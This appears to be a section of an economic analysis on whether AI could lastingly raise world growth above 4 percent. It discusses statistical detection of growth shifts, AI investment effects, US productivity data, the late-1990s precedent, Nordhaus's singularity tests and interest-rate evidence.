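In the IMF's PPP-weighted figures, world growth averaged about 3.4 percent a year from 1980 to 2025, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a single year and the average. Good and bad years partly cancel out over a longer period. If each year is independent of the last, the uncertainty that remains is:

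> standard error = standard deviation/√(number of years)

If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of a five-year average is 1.5/√5, or about 0.7 points. Statisticians usually treat a change as real once it is at least two standard errors. A one-point rise in growth would meet that threshold after about nine years, when the standard error falls to 0.5 points.

Booms and slumps often last longer than a year, so five good years in a row may have a single lucky cause. Between 1980 and 2019, the correlation between one year's growth and the next was about 0.3. It therefore takes considerably more years of fast growth to identify a lasting change than it would if each year were independent.

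| Period used | Standard deviation | Correlation with previous year | Standard error over five years | Years for a one-point rise to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–2019, ignoring the correlation | 1.2 | – | 0.5 | 6 |
| 1980–2019 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 1980–2025 | 1.5 | about 0 | 0.7 | 9 |

The correlation disappears in the longer period because the 2020 slump came right before the 2021 rebound. That doesn't mean booms have become shorter, so ten years is the safer figure. Even then, we would have only a 50% chance of detecting the rise, because random variation pushes measured growth below the true average as often as above it.

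A larger rise in growth can be detected much sooner. A rise of 0.7 percentage points, the smallest gap between forecast growth and 4 percent, would take about 20 years to detect, while a rise of 1.8 points, the largest gap, would take about three.

A five-year average above 4 percent is therefore weak evidence, by itself, of a lasting change. If the true average stayed at 3.4 percent, a five-year average would still exceed 4 percent about one time in five. Growth averaged more than 4 percent in six of the 36 overlapping five-year periods up to 2019, which is a similar share.

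Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that average growth has risen from 3.3 to 4.3 percent, and the world economy then grows by 4.3 percent a year for five years. That outcome is about 2.8 times as likely if the average has risen as if it hasn't, so their estimate should rise only to about 41 percent.

### Other false signals

Chance is not the only thing that can push growth above 4 percent for a while.

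| Possible false signal | Check |
|---|---|
| Recovery from recession | Start the average at the previous peak |
| Investment boom | See whether growth continues after investment stops rising |
| Credit | Include the next downturn in the average |
| Stock building | Use final sales, which leave out changes in stocks |
| New country weights | Recalculate every year with the same weights |
| Revisions | Wait for at least one full annual revision |

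Some spending, such as building up inventories, can raise growth only briefly. Suppose companies normally add goods worth 0.5 percent of GDP to their inventories each year, and this year they add 1 percent. Growth rises by half a percentage point. If they add 1 percent again next year, inventories contribute nothing to growth, and if they return to 0.5 percent, inventories subtract half a point. Xinhua reports that energy inventories have fallen sharply in 2026, so refilling them could make growth in a later year look stronger than it is.

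Credit can keep a boom going for longer. Households and companies that borrow can spend more than they earn for several years, but they have to cut back when lenders stop. The AI industry has an unusual form of this risk because AI companies invest in, lend to and buy from one another. If a chip maker lends an AI company the money to buy its chips, producing those chips adds to GDP even if no outside customer ever pays for the AI.

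### The AI investment boom of 2025 and 2026

AI investment, like stock building, contributes to growth through the change in spending, not its level. The IEA's figures imply that the largest technology companies will invest about $300 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. That is about 0.24 percent of world output at market exchange rates, so it directly adds about a quarter of a percentage point to world growth. The contribution is smaller if some of the money goes on higher chip prices or comes out of other investment.

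If the companies invested $700 billion again in 2027, AI investment would add nothing to growth that year. To fill a 0.7-point gap on its own, it would have to rise by about $860 billion every year, and after five years it would be more than $4 trillion a year higher. A construction boom could not keep world growth above 4 percent for long unless the output of the finished data centres rose to match.

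Equipment spending adds less to American GDP than the amount spent when some of the equipment is imported, because statisticians subtract imports. If an American company buys $100 of equipment, $70 of it from South Korea, the purchase directly adds $30 to American GDP.

| | United States | South Korea | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Exports minus imports | −$70 | $70 | $0 |
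| Added to GDP | $30 | $70 | $100 |

EnterpriseAM reports an OECD estimate that the American economy would have shrunk by 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025 without AI investment. Estimates like this exaggerate the effect if they remove the investment but not the imports that came with it. Without that investment, some of the workers and money would also have gone to other projects.

Once spending on AI equipment stops rising, further gains in output have to come from using the equipment. Suppose $700 billion of equipment earns 25 percent a year, which is enough to replace it every five years and leave a 5 percent return. It then adds about $175 billion to yearly output, or 0.14 percent of the world total, but $140 billion of that only covers wear and obsolescence. A larger effect requires AI to raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the companies that use it.

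The boom could also end abruptly. The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world's economy* (2026) describes an OECD scenario in which AI shares crash while energy prices stay high. World growth would be 0.7 percentage points lower in 2027 and 0.6 points lower in 2028, reducing it from 3.3 percent to 2.6 and 2.7 percent. A fall in AI shares alone would presumably reduce growth less.

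A Bloomberg scenario in *全球经济面临哪些AI风险* (冯, 2026) is closer to a pure AI crash. American shares fall by 20 percent, riskier borrowers pay more to borrow, and data-centre investment stops for a time. World output is 1.3 percent lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and American growth almost stops.

Either scenario would lower a five-year average of world growth by about a quarter of a percentage point. A period that would otherwise have averaged 4.2 percent would fall just short of four percent, even if AI were making companies much more productive.

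### What American productivity figures show

The United States has the most detailed recent data on productivity. The figures below are for output per hour in businesses outside farming, and come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
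| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, annualised | 4.9 |

Productivity growth of 4.9 percent in the latest quarter was the highest since 2020, but figures for a single quarter are very noisy, and the first estimate for this one was 3.6 percent. Growth over the whole year was also revised, from 2.1 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent.

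The longer periods are more informative. U.S. productivity has clearly grown faster since 2019 than in the twelve years before, but so far this has only brought growth back to about its average since 1947.

How much of this comes from AI is also unclear. The San Francisco Federal Reserve Bank's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026) puts growth in output per hour at 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022. To explain the whole difference, AI would have had to raise output per hour by about 3.5 percent in three and a half years. That is nearly the increase that would result if all the time European workers say AI saves them went into producing more.

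*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, concludes that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far, and that the recent improvement probably has causes that predate generative AI. The economists did most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter, but their conclusion is still plausible because most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

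More encouragingly, the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that, since generative AI arrived, productivity has grown much faster in the information sector than in the economy as a whole, and much faster than is usual for that sector. The sector includes software and publishing, where companies adopted AI early. The timing is consistent with AI having caused the faster growth, but doesn't prove that it did.

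Errors in the count of working hours could distort all these figures. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* explains that many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the staff numbers they report to statisticians, but the state insurance records that statisticians later use to correct those numbers omit these workers. If official hours grew by 0.2 percent over the year and true hours by 0.5 percent, productivity growth would be about 2.1 percent instead of 2.4.

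### The American acceleration after 1995

The best precedent for a technology boom of this kind is the spread of computers and the internet. According to the San Francisco Fed's figures, output per hour grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004. After those nine years, it was about 17 percent higher than it would have been with growth of 1.5 percent a year.

Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology explained about two-thirds of the acceleration in US labour productivity growth in the late 1990s. Robert Gordon was more sceptical. He argued at the time that much of the improvement came from the business cycle and from the production of computers and other durable goods, and he saw little sign of a lasting gain elsewhere.

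The crash in technology shares in 2000 then tested whether the productivity gains depended on the boom. Technology investment fell, and the economy went into recession in 2001. Output per hour still grew by about 4 percent in 2002, while GDP grew by less than 2 percent, which suggests that the gains did not come only from the boom. Gains had spread to industries that used computers, such as retailing.

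But the faster growth ended soon afterwards. John Fernald, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, later found that the slowdown began before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that produced information technology or used it heavily. This suggests companies had already made the easiest improvements. The technology had raised the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate.

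A one-point rise in world growth also takes about nine years to stand out from the noise. If an AI boom lasted that long, a forecaster who waited for proof in the GDP figures could become most confident in the new growth rate just as the boom was ending.

The episode also did little to raise world growth. The American economy grew by more than 4 percent in every year from 1997 to 2000, but world growth averaged only about 3.8 percent from 1996 to 2000, partly because of the Asian financial crisis.

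### Indicators that should move before GDP

If AI is changing the growth regime, some of its effects should appear before anyone can detect a change in average GDP growth.

| Indicator | Sign of a lasting change | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|
| TFP, adjusted for how hard companies use their equipment | Several years of faster growth | No clear break yet |
| Capital's share of income | A sustained rise | About 47 percent of US business output, a record |
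| Prices of investment goods | A faster fall after quality adjustment | AI data-centre costs down 20 percent since 2023, but memory chips dearer |
| Productivity outside technology | Gains in many industries | US manufacturing down 0.1 percent over the year |
| Long-term real interest rates | A rise caused by expected growth | About 2 percent in the US at the end of 2025 |

Adjusted TFP is the most direct of these measures. In a boom, factories run extra shifts and employees work harder, so output rises even if production methods haven't improved. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series removes the estimated effect of this extra effort. It also separates equipment from other output, which helps show whether gains extend beyond the production of machines. The bank attributes part of the recent improvement in output per hour to investment and harder use of existing resources,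 so a smaller share can be due to technology.

The capital share has changed the most, but the change is hard to interpret. Workers received 52.7 percent of output in the third quarter, the smallest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Automation would reduce the labour share, but so would companies raising prices faster than wages, and profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations did rise by 18.7 percent over the year. The labour share has also been falling since about 2000, long before companies had AI that could replace workers.

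The two price measures conflict because only one adjusts for quality. Carollo and colleagues report rising prices for memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres. 冯 reports an OECD estimate that AI data-centre equipment and buildings of the same quality have become 20 percent cheaper since 2023, or roughly 7 percent a year. Frontier chips now provide 49 percent more computing per dollar each year. A lasting change in growth would require other machines to get cheaper too, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation.

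Gains outside technology matter because a small industry adds little to total growth, however fast it improves. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* reports that, by July, the American industries most exposed to AI had not pulled further ahead of the rest.

All five readings rely mainly on American data. World growth depends more on China, India and other emerging economies, where such data often appear later and in less detail. A sustained rise in adjusted TFP in both the United States and a few large emerging economies would be much stronger evidence of a lasting change in world growth than a rise in the United States alone.

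### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

William Nordhaus proposed more formal tests in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He used "singularity" to mean a point after which computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply and without an obvious limit.

The tests depend on how easily information can replace other inputs. As computing gets cheaper, its share of the economy shrinks if the elasticity of substitution is below one, as in the Baumol effect, and grows if the elasticity is above one. If computing starts at 3 percent of costs and the elasticity is 2, a 100-fold increase in computing raises its share to about 24 percent, and a 10,000-fold increase raises it to about 76 percent. The whole economy then grows almost as fast as computing.

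An economy approaching that point should have several visible features:

- Spending on information products rises as a share of total spending.
- Productivity growth speeds up.
- Capital receives a growing share of income, and computers and software become a larger part of all capital.
- The capital stock grows faster relative to output, and capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate.
- Wages grow faster and faster, because human labour is scarce compared with machines.

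Nordhaus found that most of the tests failed. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was the share of computers and software in the capital stock, but so slowly that a singularity still seemed at least many decades away.

Newer data would change this only a little. The capital share has continued to rise and investment in computing has grown sharply, but real hourly pay in American business rose by only 0.7 percent in the latest year. Jones and Tonetti's figures also show that information technology earned a smaller share of business income in recent years than around 2000. The investment boom may eventually reverse that decline, but heavy spending on computers has not yet led to high income from them.

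These tests suit growth of 30 percent much better than growth of 4 percent. The earlier calculations showed that AI could add one or two percentage points to growth for years even with an elasticity well below one. In that case, computing's share of spending would shrink, and the economy could fail most of Nordhaus's tests while growing by more than 4 percent.

### The argument from interest rates

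Financial markets can show what growth investors expect further ahead. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that expectations of very rapid growth should raise long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting expected inflation) before that growth arrives.

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then demand higher rates. A standard formula expresses this as:

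> real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption per person

Impatience is how much people prefer consumption now simply because it comes sooner. The number θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer, and economists often set it between 1 and 2.

Fear of a catastrophe also raises real interest rates, because people have little reason to save for a future that may not come. Low long-term rates would therefore suggest that investors expect neither explosive growth nor human extinction soon. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the growth part of this argument with data from several countries, in which higher expected growth went with higher real rates.

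The argument is much weaker for growth of 4 percent, because the expected rise in rates is so small.

| Change in expected growth | Rise in real rates if θ is 1 | Rise if θ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From 3 to 30 percent | 27 points | 54 points |
| From 3 to 4 percent | 1 point | 2 points |
| From 3 to 4 percent, starting in five years (ten-year bond) | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| A 20 percent chance of a rise from 3 to 4 percent | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |

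Central bank policy, government debt and an ageing population can easily move rates by as much as the last two rows show. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected American government bonds was about 2 percent at the end of 2025, compared with about 4 percent in early 2000. The 2025 yield is strong evidence that investors as a group did not expect 30 percent growth within ten years, but it is compatible with a fairly good chance of 4 percent.

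The formula also leaves out reasons why AI might lower interest rates. Workers who fear losing their jobs may save more. If most of the gains go to a small group of shareholders, other households won't expect to be richer, so they won't save less. People might also want more money for the future if AI leads to treatments that let them live longer in good health.

Investors may also be wrong. Few of them specialise in AI, and someone who bets on higher interest rates may have to wait years for others to agree. Halperin and colleagues' argument therefore shows what investors expect but not whether they are right.

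In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how American bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields, including those on inflation-protected bonds, typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple formula, that would mean that investors lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes were less likely. With so few releases, other news could have affected the result.

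A rise in interest rates would also be ambiguous. Companies borrowing to build data centres can push rates up whether or not the data centres prove useful, and central banks are also tightening policy to fight inflation. Higher real rates would be more convincing evidence of a lasting change in growth if adjusted TFP were also rising outside the technology industry.

### Judging growth and productivity together

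Judging whether a rise in growth is lasting depends on both measured growth and its cause. In the table below, high growth means a five-year average above 4 percent that passes the checks for rebounds, weights and revisions. Strong AI-driven productivity means that AI adds at least 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points a year to world TFP growth, the amount needed to close the gap to 4 percent once investment has responded.

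| | Strong AI-driven productivity | Weak AI-driven productivity |
|---|---|---|
| High measured growth | Probably a new regime, though it may last only until the gains have spread. Raise long-term forecasts. | A boom, or catch-up growth in poorer countries. Expect a boom to fade, and judge catch-up by its own causes. |
| Low measured growth | War, ageing, a financial crash or poor measurement is hiding the gains. Find out which, and whether it is temporary. | No new regime. Keep forecasts near 3 percent. |

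The world economy is currently in the bottom right of the table. Faster growth in the American information sector is some reason to think it could move left, but one sector of one country is far from enough. If it does move, productivity may well improve before GDP does, as it did in the United States in 2002.

A fall in AI investment would be the most useful test. If adjusted TFP kept growing quickly in hospitals, shops and factories after data-centre construction slowed, it would be hard to attribute that growth to the boom.
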